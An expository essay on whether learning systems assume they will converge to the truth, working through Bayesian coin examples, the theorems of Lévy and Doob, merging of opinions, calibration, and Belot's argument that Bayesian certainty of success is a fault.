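# Do learning systems assume in advance that they will converge to the truth?

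## What does it mean for a learner to converge to the truth?

A learner is any rule, person or machine that turns a growing body of data into beliefs or predictions. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proved many theorems showing that a learner of a certain kind, given enough data, will end up believing the truth or predicting correctly. The idea is older than most of the theorems. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held in the late nineteenth century that generalizing from experience is justified only because anyone who persists with the method must eventually correct the errors it leads to. The strength of this claim depends on what "must" means, as the example of a coin shows.

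### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a learner watches someone toss a bent coin over and over. The coin's bias, θ, is the chance that it lands heads on any one toss. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The data stream is the record of the tosses, imagined as running forever. At any time, the learner has seen only a finite beginning of it.

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule. A uniform prior spreads probability evenly, so that the coin's bias is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.6 and 0.7. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. For a particular run of 100 tosses with 70 heads, a bias of θ has likelihood θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰. The learner conditions on the data by multiplying the prior weight of each hypothesis by its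 likelihood, then rescaling so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next toss.

Rossi's university lecture notes, *Bayesian Coin Toss Inference*, give the formulas. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean after n tosses with h heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the learner's probability that the next toss will land heads. So 70 heads in 100 tosses give a mean of 71/102, or about 0.696. The standard deviation, roughly how far from the mean the learner expects the true bias to lie, is about 0.045, down from 0.289 before the first toss. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mean is almost the same, at 0.700, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.014. Ten times the data has narrowed the spread by a factor of about three, the square root of ten.

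A different prior affects how fast a learner converges more than what it converges to. A learner that starts out leaning towards fairness, as if it had already seen 19 heads and 19 tails, has a mean of only 0.643 after the same 100 tosses, but 0.692 after the 1,000.

Such a learner converges to the truth if its posterior probability for any interval around the coin's true bias, however narrow, tends to 1. The process is easiest to follow with only two hypotheses, as in a worked example from *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022). For a numerical version, suppose the coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and the learner begins with even odds. Each head then doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the excess of heads over tails. If the coin does favour heads, this excess grows by one every three tosses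 on average. After 30 tosses it will be around ten, which puts the odds at about a thousand to one. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads tends to two thirds, so the excess grows without limit and the learner's probability for the truth tends to 1.

### Almost surely, but by whose probability?

That last step needs a qualification, because a coin that favours heads can still land tails every time, forever. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of a fair coin that happens to land heads a third of the time in the long run. Any learner with a sensible prior would become more and more certain of the wrong bias, so no prior comes with an absolute guarantee. But by the law of large numbers, all the misleading streams together have probability zero, so a learner with a sensible prior converges to the truth with probability 1, or "almost surely". Events with probability zero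 can still happen. Any particular infinite sequence of fair tosses has probability zero, yet one of them occurs.

The claim that a learner almost surely converges, meaning with probability 1, is incomplete until it specifies the probability measure. For the coin, two natural candidates are the chance fixed by the coin's true bias and the learner's own probability, which averages the chances under all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. These can disagree completely. Suppose a learner starts out certain that θ is one third. Its prior probability for every other value is zero, and multiplying zero by a likelihood leaves zero, so no data will ever change its belief. If the true bias is 0.7, the chance that this learner converges to the truth is 0, but by the learner's own probabilities it is 1.

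The same stubborn learner shows the difference between a stronger and a weaker guarantee. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, should that hypothesis be true, the posterior concentrates around it with chance 1. The stronger guarantee is that the prior is consistent at every hypothesis, as it ideally would be. Such a prior is easy to find for a coin. Belot cites the statistician David Freedman's 1963 result that, when the number of possible outcomes is finite, a prior is consistent at exactly those hypotheses whose every neighbourhood has positive prior probability. The uniform prior meets this condition at every possible bias of the coin, so it is consistent at all of them.

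The weaker kind of guarantee holds only on average over the prior. Its classic form is a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out the proof. Suppose the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, and the data are then generated from it. Then the posterior concentrates around the truth with probability 1. That probability is an average, weighted by the prior, of the chances of success under the various hypotheses. Since none of those chances can exceed 1, their average can equal 1 only if the chance of success is 1 under every hypothesis outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

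For the learner who is certain of one third, the exceptional set contains every other bias, yet the theorem still holds for that learner. Miller thinks that critics who dwell on such cases miss the point, since a well-chosen prior can make the set very small. For the coin, any prior with positive density everywhere shrinks it to a set of total length zero. But he grants that we can't tell from the theorem whether a given hypothesis is in the set. His view seems right, and this limitation matters to anyone who cares about the actual coin rather than a typical draw from the prior.

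### How soon?

This leaves open how long convergence takes. Lin distinguishes the possibilities using the question of whether all ravens are black. After each raven, the learner answers "yes" or "no", or suspends judgment. Convergence is uniform if some fixed number of ravens is enough for the right answer in every possible world. No method achieves that here, because after any fixed number of black ravens, answering "yes" is wrong if a later raven is white, and any other response misses the truth if all ravens are black.

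A learner converges pointwise if, in each possible world, it eventually becomes right and stays right, though the time this takes may differ from world to world. Answering "yes" until a nonblack raven turns up achieves this, but the learner may never know that it has converged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes this point with a phrase from William James, that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

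Pointwise convergence also doesn't limit how foolish a learner's answers can be before it converges, a complaint the philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised in 1945. A learner could answer "no" after a thousand black ravens and still converge to the truth. Lin replies that we should require more where possible, and here we can require stability, which means that once the learner has the truth, it never gives it up. Stability rules out answering "no" after seeing only black ravens. A learner who does so must switch to "yes" at some point if the black ravens keep coming, or it will fail in the world where all ravens are black. But if a white raven appears after the switch, "no" was true all along, so the learner violated stability by abandoning it.

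When chance is involved, the standard has to be weaker still, because a finite run of coin tosses never determines the coin's bias exactly. Statisticians require only that, for any margin of error and any probability short of 1, there is a sample size beyond which the estimate falls within the margin with at least that probability.

### Finding the truth, predicting, keeping up with rivals

A learner might aim to identify the true hypothesis or simply to predict the next observation, and it can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. Belot imagines someone who hears the results of coin tosses and has to work out which way the coin is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Hypotheses are identifiable when different ones predict different data. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination, because hypotheses that differ only in denomination predict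 the same tosses. For the same reason, not knowing the denomination doesn't make the learner's forecasts any worse.

Knowing the truth also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. A learner who knows that a coin's bias is exactly 0.7 will still call about three tosses in ten wrongly. Belot (2020) offers several definitions of predicting correctly in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. If the task is to guess the next outcome, success could mean that every guess is right from some point on, or, less strictly, that the proportion of wrong guesses shrinks to zero. If the task is to state the chance of the next outcome, success could mean that the stated chances become arbitrarily accurate. The coin learner with a uniform prior succeeds at forecasting the chance but fails at guessing the outcome by both standards, unless the coin always lands the same way.

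A third aim, defined without reference to truth, is to do about as well as the best available rival. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) calls one version of this "prediction with expert advice". In this version, the learner's regret is how much more it has lost than the expert who did best in hindsight. If one expert always predicts heads, another always predicts tails, and 70 of 100 tosses land heads, the better expert makes 30 mistakes. A learner who makes 34 has a regret of 4. In the most common form of the problem, nobody assumes anything about where the data come from, and an adversary who knows the learner's strategy may be choosing them.

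Lin treats a similar aim, finding the most useful of the available predictors, as convergence to the truth, because "which of these is the most useful?" has a true answer. But a learner that finds this answer will still predict badly if all the available predictors are bad.

A learner built for one of these aims often serves the others as well, but not always. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), an overview of how statisticians choose between models, notes that even when a procedure cannot reliably pick out the best model, other models may predict just as well in the limit. The aims can also conflict. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a 2005 theorem by the statistician Yuhong Yang that, in regression (fitting curves to data), no selection procedure can both converge on the true model and keep its worst-case error shrinking at the best possible rate.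 So a proof that a learner will predict well does not by itself show that it will find the truth, or vice versa.

### What "assume in advance" might mean

Whatever the aim, the guarantee is that the learner will succeed if certain conditions hold. For the coin, Rossi lists two conditions, that the chance of heads is the same on every toss and that the tosses are independent. Without them, the learner can fail to converge. Suppose the stream runs one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. The share of heads then swings between about one third and two thirds forever, and the learner's posterior swings with it, becoming more sharply peaked each time. There is no fixed bias to find, and the learner is misspecified, which means that the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers.

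The other guarantees have conditions too. Doob's theorem requires the hypotheses to be identifiable. The raven method requires that a nonblack raven, if one exists, would eventually be observed. A regret guarantee can hold without conditions on the data, but only because it is weak. A learner can have no regret and still predict very badly if every expert does.

The claim that a learner assumes it will converge to the truth could be about what the learner believes. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to its own eventual success, just as it assigns one to the next ten tosses landing heads. According to *Pride and Probability*, the standard theorems show that in a wide range of situations such learners expect their future probabilities to converge to the truth almost surely. Here "almost surely" means with probability 1 under the learner's own prior.

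The remark could instead be about what must be true of the world for the theorem to apply. Whoever relies on the theorem makes this kind of assumption, but the learner need not. For example, a counter that displays the fraction of heads so far has no beliefs, but the proof that this fraction tends to the coin's bias still requires independent tosses and a constant bias.

Or it could be about what is built into the learner's design: which hypotheses it considers, how its prior weights them, and whatever else makes it prefer some generalizations to others that fit the data equally well. The last of these is called inductive bias. The learner who answers "yes" after a single black raven has a strong inductive bias, even though it assigns no probabilities. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that many standard machine-learning algorithms are best understood as needing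 a model, which represents a bias, each time they are applied. Their guarantees are relative to that model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no such model has a justification that holds in every situation.

These senses are easy to confuse, partly because they sometimes coincide. Peirce wanted a guarantee that an inquirer could give from the inside, covering every world compatible with what the inquirer does not doubt. For that inquirer, what the theorem requires is the same as what the learner believes, but in general the two can differ. A learner who is certain that θ is one third has a bias built into its design and is sure that it will succeed, but if the coin's bias is 0.7, the world does not meet the condition for success. Whether learning systems assume in advance that they will converge to the truth is therefore three questions, and they do not all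 have the same answer.

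## Why is a Bayesian learner certain that it will succeed?

Before any data arrive, a Bayesian learner can calculate the probability that it will end up believing the truth. For a very wide range of questions, that probability is exactly 1. This certainty follows from having coherent probabilities and conditioning on what one observes, so it needs no separate assumption. The classic proofs are Paul Lévy's theorem of 1937 and Doob's theorem of 1949, which rest on the same idea.

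### Lévy's theorem

Lévy's theorem concerns hypotheses about the data stream itself, such as "the share of heads tends to one half" or "the coin lands tails only finitely often". Let μ be the learner's prior over infinite sequences of tosses, and let A be a hypothesis of this kind. After n tosses, the learner's probability for A is μ(A | x₁, …, xₙ). For hypotheses, the version in *Pride and Probability* comes to this:

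μ(A | x₁, …, xₙ) → 1 if A is true of the stream, and → 0 if A is false of it,

for every stream outside a set to which μ itself gives probability zero. The same holds for any numerical quantity that depends on the stream and has a finite expected value. The learner's successive estimates of it converge to the actual value.

The proof starts from the fact that the learner's probability for a hypothesis is a martingale, which means that the learner expects its next value, on average, to equal its present value. If the learner expected new evidence to raise the probability, it should have raised it already. With the coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, a learner that gives the two hypotheses equal probability gives the first toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. A head would raise its probability for "favours heads" to 2/3 and a tail would lower it to 1/3, which average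 1/2. After one head, it gives a second head a probability of 5/9. A second head would raise its probability for "favours heads" from 2/3 to 4/5 and a tail would return it to 1/2, so the expected value is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3.

A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 settles down with probability 1. If a ticket pays 1 when A is true, a trader could buy one whenever the learner's probability for A falls to 0.4 or below and sell it once the probability reaches 0.6. The trader always deals at the learner's current probability, which the learner considers a fair price, so the learner expects the trader to make zero profit on average. But each completed round trip earns at least 0.2, and an unsold ticket can lose at most 0.4. The expected number of round trips therefore can't exceed two, and the learner gives probability zero to an endless series of them. The same is true for any other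 pair of levels, so the learner gives probability 1 to its opinion eventually settling.

We must still show that the opinion settles on the truth. For any small margin, there is a hypothesis B about finitely many tosses for which the learner's prior probability that A and B differ in truth value is below the margin. Once the learner has seen those tosses, it knows whether B is true. Its probability for A will then, on average, be within the margin of B's truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), and so within twice the margin of A's. Since the margin can be as small as we like, the limit must be A's truth value.

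That last step works only if the data bear on the question. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, calls evidence complete when it eventually informs the learner about every event of interest. Coin tosses are not complete evidence about whether the coin is a nickel or a dime. A learner that sees no connection between denomination and bias knows in advance that it will never move from its starting probability. As Belot notes, Bayesian learners readily admit that they may fail at such problems. The proof also needs countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive events, which some philosophers reject.

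The theorem allows a learner to fail even when the evidence is complete. Suppose a learner is certain that a coin is fair, and the question is whether the first tail will come in an even-numbered block of ten tosses. If the coin in fact lands heads forever, the right answer is no. But at the start of each even-numbered block, the learner is almost certain that a tail will come in the next ten tosses, so its probability for "yes" is about 0.999. After ten heads it falls to about 0.001, and after ten more it is back at 0.999. The all-heads stream is therefore in the learner's failure set for this question, although the learner gave that stream probability zero at the outset.

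### Doob's theorem

Doob's theorem, unlike Lévy's, concerns the chances that generate the data. It guarantees consistency at every hypothesis outside a set of prior probability zero. Miller also gives a guarantee about estimates. Suppose that the true hypothesis θ is drawn at random from the learner's prior, that the observations are drawn independently from the distribution θ fixes, and that no two hypotheses fix the same distribution. Then the learner's posterior mean of any numerical quantity g(θ) with a finite prior expectation converges to the true value, with probability 1 under the joint distribution of hypothesis and data.

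As before, the learner's estimate of g is a martingale and converges. The remaining step is to show that the complete infinite stream would identify the true hypothesis. By the law of large numbers, the long-run frequencies determine the distribution, and the distribution determines the hypothesis because no two hypotheses share one. Miller calls Doob's own argument "hardly even a sketch" and points out that a rigorous proof is surprisingly hard, because the rule that maps streams to hypotheses must be regular enough for probabilities to apply to it.

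### Sure of success, and wrong

In both theorems, the learner's own prior gives the exceptions probability zero, so coherence requires the learner to be certain that it will succeed. Coherence is a modest requirement. Nielsen recounts an argument by the philosopher Frank Ramsey: if someone's prices for bets violate the laws of probability, there is a set of bets, each at a price that person thinks fair, that together are sure to lose them money. The argument doesn't mention finding the truth. Yet a learner with countably additive probabilities would contradict its own prior if it claimed to be only 90 percent confident of eventually succeeding on one of Lévy's questions.

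A learner that starts out certain that a coin has a one-in-three chance of landing heads is as coherent as any other. It gives probability 1 to the claim that the share of heads will tend to one third, both before the first toss and after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, a result it must attribute to chance. Even if the coin's chance of heads is really 0.7, the learner remains certain that it will succeed.

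The learner with a uniform prior gives itself the same probability of success, but it deserves much more trust because its prior is consistent at every possible bias. A learner with any countably additive prior is certain that it will succeed, so this certainty is no evidence that its prior is good.

### Will two learners come to agree?

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem about two learners who have different priors and watch the same stream. They measured the learners' disagreement by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities the two assign to the same event. This distance is 0 if the learners agree about everything and 1 if one is certain of something that the other is certain is false.

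The theorem requires absolute continuity. Learner P is absolutely continuous with respect to learner Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, which means Q has ruled out nothing that P thinks possible. If this holds and the two share complete evidence, P assigns probability 1 to the distance between their posteriors tending to 0. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains that if the condition also holds in the other direction, Q assigns probability 1 to this too.

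The coin learner with a uniform prior and the one who starts out leaning towards fairness meet the condition in both directions, so each is certain that they will merge. To merge, they must come to agree, to within any margin, about every event in the infinite future at once, including the limiting share of heads. Liang stresses that this requires more than both learners finding the coin's bias.

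A small change to one prior breaks the condition. Suppose P puts half its probability on the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other half evenly over all biases, while Q is uniform over all biases. Q then gives probability zero to the share of heads tending to exactly one half, while P gives it probability one half. If the coin is fair, P's probability for exact fairness will tend to 1 while Q's stays at 0, so the distance between them tends to its maximum. If the coin has any other bias, P's probability for exact fairness tends to 0 and the two merge. Q assigns probability 1 to their merging, because P gives positive probability to every event that Q does, but P assigns it a probability of only one half.

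Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in a joint chapter that this pattern is general. Any P splits into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, with some weight δ (one half in the example), and a part that puts all its probability on events to which Q gives probability 0. If the two learners share complete evidence, P must give probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarizing, where the distance between them tends to 1. P can't coherently give positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6, say, or fluctuating forever.

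Such polarization matters more in some cases than in others. When P and Q polarize over the fair coin, both end up giving heads on the next toss a probability close to one half, and they disagree about something that no finite number of tosses could settle. But if one learner is certain that the bias is one third and another is certain that it is two thirds, they will disagree about the probabilities for every toss, even though each is certain that it will succeed.

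Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. They note that in large spaces of possibilities, there is no single prior with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous. The condition is also a poor measure of how much two people disagree. It allows them to give the same event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but not 0.000001 and 0. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about what has probability zero might help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this comes close to begging the question if the issue is whether real communities meet the condition. Their case seems convincing. People who already agree about what is possible can expect their opinions to merge, but coherence alone doesn't guarantee that agreement.

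In the short run, shared evidence can make even reasonable people disagree more. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt from earlier work, two people give rain tomorrow probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both think a certain coin is fair and independent of the weather, so they both give a probability of one half to the statement "heads and rain, or tails and no rain". After they see the coin land heads, their probabilities for that statement become 0.1 and 0.9.

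All these results hold with probability 1, but they don't specify the streams on which learners merge. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, characterize these streams for a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the next observation. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, in which a stream is random relative to a prior if it passes every test for atypicality that a computer program could carry out. Martin-Löf randomness and Schnorr randomness are two versions of this idea, with different limits on the tests. Roughly, a stream is random relative to a learner's prior exactly when the learner's forecasts merge along it with those of every computable rival that started out close enough to the learner, and do so fast enough that the sum of all their disagreements is finite.

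This replaces an unspecified set of good streams with a definite one, but the result still depends on the learner's prior. For the learner who is certain that the coin's bias is one third, a stream is random relative to the prior only if a third of its tosses land heads, which excludes typical streams from a coin with a bias of 0.7.

### Expecting to be well calibrated

A Bayesian learner is also certain that its forecasts will be well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which she announced a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for her other figures. In 1982, A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. As Oakes (1985) restates the result, it holds with probability one according to the forecaster's initial prior. The reason is similar to before. Given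 everything she knows on the day, she expects the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and her forecast to be zero on average, so according to her prior, her errors must average out.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a Bayesian forecaster always expects to be calibrated if she knows all the previous outcomes, but may not without that feedback. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, with equal probability, and the forecaster never sees how it lands. She will put the chance of heads at 50 percent every time. But she knows that the long-run share of heads will be either two thirds or one third, so she is certain that she will be badly calibrated.

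Dawid thought that his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. Suppose that for ten years it has rained on half of the days when a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain. She might reasonably suspect that something is wrong with her whole method. But her prior gave probability zero to her being miscalibrated forever, and conditioning on ten years of weather cannot raise it. She can change her forecasts, but she must remain certain that they will eventually become calibrated.

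No prior makes this confidence safe either. Oakes proved that no prior is "self-calibrating", meaning calibrated whatever happens. Suppose it rains whenever the forecaster gives rain a probability of one half or less, and stays dry whenever she gives it more. Her forecasts will be badly calibrated. But she gave each day's weather a probability of at most one half, so her prior probability for the first n days is at most 1/2ⁿ, and for the whole sequence it is zero. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* returns to a question that Dawid raised, whether it is rational for such forecasters to be certain that they are calibrated.

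### An answer to doubts about induction?

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, used theorems of this kind in the 1950s to answer the complaint that Bayesianism is too subjective. If any coherent prior is acceptable, it seems scientists might disagree forever. Savage replied that their differences would disappear as evidence accumulated. In 1963, he, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman wrote that this merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective.

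In 1984 the philosopher Brian Skyrms used the theorems to answer a more basic doubt. Someone might accept Lévy's theorem and still ask why they should believe that the actual stream is not one of the exceptions. Skyrms replied that the question is out of place because the probability in the theorem measures the questioner's own opinion, so a coherent questioner is already certain that the stream is not an exception. On this view, as *Pride and Probability* puts it, a coherent person cannot be a sceptic about learning from experience. The article also grants that there is no external guarantee that the person will succeed.

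Critics think this concession gives up the most important point. Clark Glymour objected in 1980 that the theorem shows only that rational Bayesians are certain they will find the truth in the limit, not that they will find it. Earman complained in 1992 of the results' "narcissistic character". Kevin Kelly pointed out in 1996 that a failure set can have probability zero and still contain uncountably many streams, and he blamed countable additivity for hiding this. Belot has since argued that the learner's certainty is itself a fault.

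The critics are right that a learner may not in fact find the truth, as the coin learner certain of one third shows. Savage's reply about objectivity is also weaker than it looks, because it applies only to people whose priors already agree about what is possible.

Skyrms's argument works against someone who has coherent, countably additive probabilities and professes to doubt their own eventual success, but it rules out less scepticism than it seems to. For the learner who is certain that the chance of heads is one third, no record of past tosses changes what to expect of the next one. A sceptic about induction believes something very close to this, yet Lévy's theorem still applies to the learner. The learner is certain of converging only because it will see each toss for itself and is already sure of the long-run share of heads. So the theorem does not show that a coherent person must treat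 the past as a guide to the future.

Nielsen considers whether Bayesians could answer Glymour and Earman by removing the words "almost surely". He asks only that, along a given stream, the learner's probability for every event settle on some value, whether or not it matches the truth. He proves that this happens exactly when the prior probabilities of the learner's successive bodies of evidence all stay above some fixed positive number. Coin tossing does not meet this condition. Under a uniform prior, a particular run of 100 tosses with 70 heads has a probability of about 3 in 10²⁸, and as the run gets longer its probability approaches zero. So for every infinite stream of tosses there is some question, like the one about the first tail and the blocks of ten, on which this learner's probability would never settle.

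## Is this certainty a fault?

The philosopher Gordon Belot thinks this certainty is a fault. Everyone accepts that a Bayesian learner can fail to find the truth. Belot objects that, under the theory, the learner must assign this failure a probability of zero. He calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

In Belot's main example, a learner sees an infinite stream of bits one at a time and tries to determine whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one finite block forever. The bits might record coin tosses or the binary digits of a physical constant. No finite amount of data settles the question, because every finite beginning has both periodic and nonperiodic continuations. Mathematicians call a set of streams dense if every finite beginning has a continuation in it, so the periodic streams and the nonperiodic streams each form a dense set. The periodic streams are also countable,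 meaning that a single list can contain them all, because a finite block specifies each one. Belot's argument works for any countable dense set, such as the streams that are eventually constant.

He requires only that the learner's probability for "periodic" eventually stay at or above one half if the stream is periodic, and below one half if it is not. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It can be reasonable to keep an open mind about whether the stream is periodic.
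2. An open-minded learner fails on topologically typical streams.
3. By Lévy's theorem, every Bayesian learner gives its own failure probability zero.
4. Someone who knows how hard the question is may reasonably think there is some chance of failing.
5. So Bayesianism forbids a reasonable attitude.

### A learner that changes its mind forever

A prior is open-minded about a set of streams if, whatever the learner has seen, some continuation would bring the learner's probability for that set to at least one half, and some other continuation would bring it below one half. This is a stronger condition than full support, which for streams of bits means giving every finite string of bits a positive probability. A learner certain that it is watching a fair coin has full support, but it will give probability zero to the stream being periodic whatever data it sees.

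Belot mixes two simpler priors to show that open-minded priors exist. Suppose the learner puts half its probability on fair coin tosses and the other half on a list of the periodic streams, ordered from short repeating blocks to long ones: 000…, 111…, 0101…, 1010…, 001001…, and so on. The first stream gets nine tenths of the list's half, or 0.45, and each later stream gets a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so the fifth gets 0.000045.

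We need only two running totals to follow this learner. The weight on fair tosses halves with every bit, whatever the bit is. The weight on periodic streams is the sum of the weights of those that still fit the data. The learner's probability for "periodic" is the second total divided by the sum of both.

| Bits seen | Weight on fair tosses | Weight on periodic streams | Probability of "periodic" |
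|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 00 | 0.125 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 001 | 0.0625 | 0.000045 | 0.0007 |
| 00100100100100 | 0.00003 | 0.000045 | 0.60 |

After two zeros, the learner rates 000… as the probable stream, but the 1 rules it out and leaves only candidates far down the list. If the bits then keep repeating 001, the weight on that candidate stays the same while the weight on fair tosses halves with each bit. At the fourteenth bit, the learner's confidence is back above one half.

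The cycle can then repeat. A 0 as the fifteenth bit breaks the pattern, and the best remaining candidate has a block of 13 bits and is more than nine thousand places down the list. It takes about 30,000 more bits to bring the learner back to "probably periodic", after which one bit can break that pattern too. The finished stream is not periodic, since this learner would have settled on any stream in its list. Yet the learner returns to "probably periodic" infinitely often. Belot says that such a stream "flummoxes" the learner. The same construction works against any open-minded prior, because the definition guarantees that, whatever the data so far, some continuation would change the learner's mind.

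### Why such streams are typical

One contrived stream would be a poor reason to doubt oneself, but Belot claims that nearly all streams are like this, in a sense of "nearly all" that doesn't use probabilities.

A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite beginning can be extended to one that no stream in the set starts with. The set of streams that contain no 1s is an example, since any beginning can be extended with a 1. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is topologically typical if the streams without it form a meagre set.

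Meagre sets can be described by a game in which two players build an infinite stream by taking turns to add finite blocks of bits, of any length. The first player wants the finished stream to belong to a certain set, and the second wants it to fall outside. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins. Take an open-minded learner, and let the set be the streams that don't flummox it. On each turn, the second player adds bits that bring the learner's probability for "periodic" to at least one half, then bits that bring it below. The probability therefore crosses one half infinitely often, whatever the first player does, and the stream flummoxes the learner. So the streams that don't flummox it form a meagre set, which means that failure is typical.

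Learners that are not open-minded fail too, though perhaps on fewer streams. For any finite beginning, if no continuation flummoxes the learner, then after some longer beginning its answer stays the same whatever follows, and that answer is wrong for some continuations. Every prior therefore has an infinite, dense failure set. Moving a little probability onto the streams where a prior fails can let the learner succeed on those streams, but it creates failures elsewhere. For example, the learner certain of fair tosses fails only on the periodic streams, while the mixture succeeds on all of those but fails on a typical set of others.

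The mixture learner nevertheless gives its failure set probability zero, because it assumes that any nonperiodic stream comes from fair tosses. Fair tosses have about one chance in 2 to the power 30,000 of following that 13-bit pattern for long enough to make the learner expect it again, and later cycles are even less likely. The learner's certainty of success therefore comes from a strong assumption about what nonperiodic streams look like.

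### No method can decide this question

The same construction defeats any rule that answers "yes" or "no" after each bit, whether or not it involves probabilities. Belot credits the essential step to Kelly and Glymour's *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989). Kelly and Glymour set out to determine exactly when inquiry can eventually answer every clear question. They used formal learning theory, which studies what a method can achieve on every stream, without averaging over streams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* takes its definitions from Kevin Kelly's 1996 book. Under these definitions, a method solves a problem if it converges to the correct answer on every stream compatible with the inquirer's background knowledge, and a yes-or-no question is decidable in the limit if some method solves it.

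Periodicity is only half decidable. A method can work down the list of periodic streams, always holding the first one that fits the data. It answers "no" when it has just changed candidates and "yes" otherwise. If the stream is periodic, the method eventually reaches the right candidate and says "yes" from then on. If the stream is not periodic, the method keeps returning to "no", but it may keep returning to "yes" as well. Kelly calls such a question verifiable in the limit. No method can both verify and refute periodicity in the limit.

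Background knowledge can make a question answerable. Suppose an inquirer knows that either all but finitely many ravens are black or all but finitely many are nonblack. If she always guesses according to the colour of the latest raven, she will eventually be right and stay right. Without that knowledge, the colours might alternate forever, and whether all but finitely many ravens are black becomes as hard a question as periodicity. Anyone who promises to answer it is therefore assuming something about the world.

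So failure here doesn't count against Bayesian learners in particular, and Belot agrees. He thinks their certainty sets them apart. Someone using the list of candidates can admit that they may never settle on an answer. Belot imagines a would-be Bayesian who compares the failure sets of different priors, picks a favourite, and still thinks the data might fall in its failure set. This combination is incoherent by Bayesian standards.

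### How many questions are like this?

Francesca Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* sorts questions by their logical complexity and examines where success is topologically typical. The positive results apply to learners with full support.

Such a learner converges on every stream if finite data always settle the question, as with whether the first hundred patients in a trial all recovered. It also converges on every stream for continuous quantities, such as the number whose binary digits make up the stream, because the early digits already confine the answer to a narrow range.

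Success is still typical, though not universal, for questions that finite data can verify if the answer is yes, or refute if it is no, and for every question decidable in the limit. The earlier question about the first tail and the blocks of ten tosses is one of these, and a learner certain that the coin is fair fails on it only if every toss lands heads.

Periodicity is one level of complexity above these questions, and from that level on the guarantee no longer holds. Zaffora Blando proves that for every prior with full support that a computer program could calculate, each higher level contains some question on which the learner succeeds only on a meagre set of streams. Her first example is whether the stream is random, in Martin-Löf's sense, relative to the learner's own prior. The learner is certain that it is, and no finite data can change that, so it is right on exactly the random streams.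 These form a meagre set, although the learner gives them probability 1. A learner can therefore fail on typical streams without being at all open-minded about the question.

### Could a Bayesian dismiss the failures?

Belot argues that the streams in a learner's failure set can't be dismissed as sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that an evil demon is deceiving us, to which a sensible person gives no weight. In his example nothing is hidden, and the learner sees every bit accurately. Each false hypothesis about which stream it is watching is eventually refuted by a bit that doesn't fit, and the learner's probability concentrates around the true stream. It goes wrong only about whether that stream is periodic. Belot seems right, since in ordinary sceptical scenarios the evidence itself is misleading or incomplete.

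Another response is to declare open-minded priors irrational for questions like this. Belot replies with the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn. Each second, a bit records which of two points on its surface is closer to Saturn's centre, and an astronomer wants to know whether the sequence is periodic. She thinks the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic in some very complicated way, and she expects chaotic motion to resemble periodic motion for long stretches. It would be strange if rationality required her to think that some finite record could settle the question whatever came afterwards.

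Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, is less impressed by open-mindedness. He points out that nobody can be open-minded about every set of streams. That would require giving each stream a positive probability, but at most countably many of the uncountably many streams can have one. Anyone who is open-minded about one question must therefore be closed-minded about others.

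He also describes a closed-minded learner that seems sensible. It watches a series of coin tosses, assumes the coin's bias is a rational number, and gives every rational value from 0 to 1 a positive probability. Once it has seen both a head and a tail, it rules out a two-headed or two-tailed coin, so its probability that the tosses will eventually become constant falls to zero and stays there.

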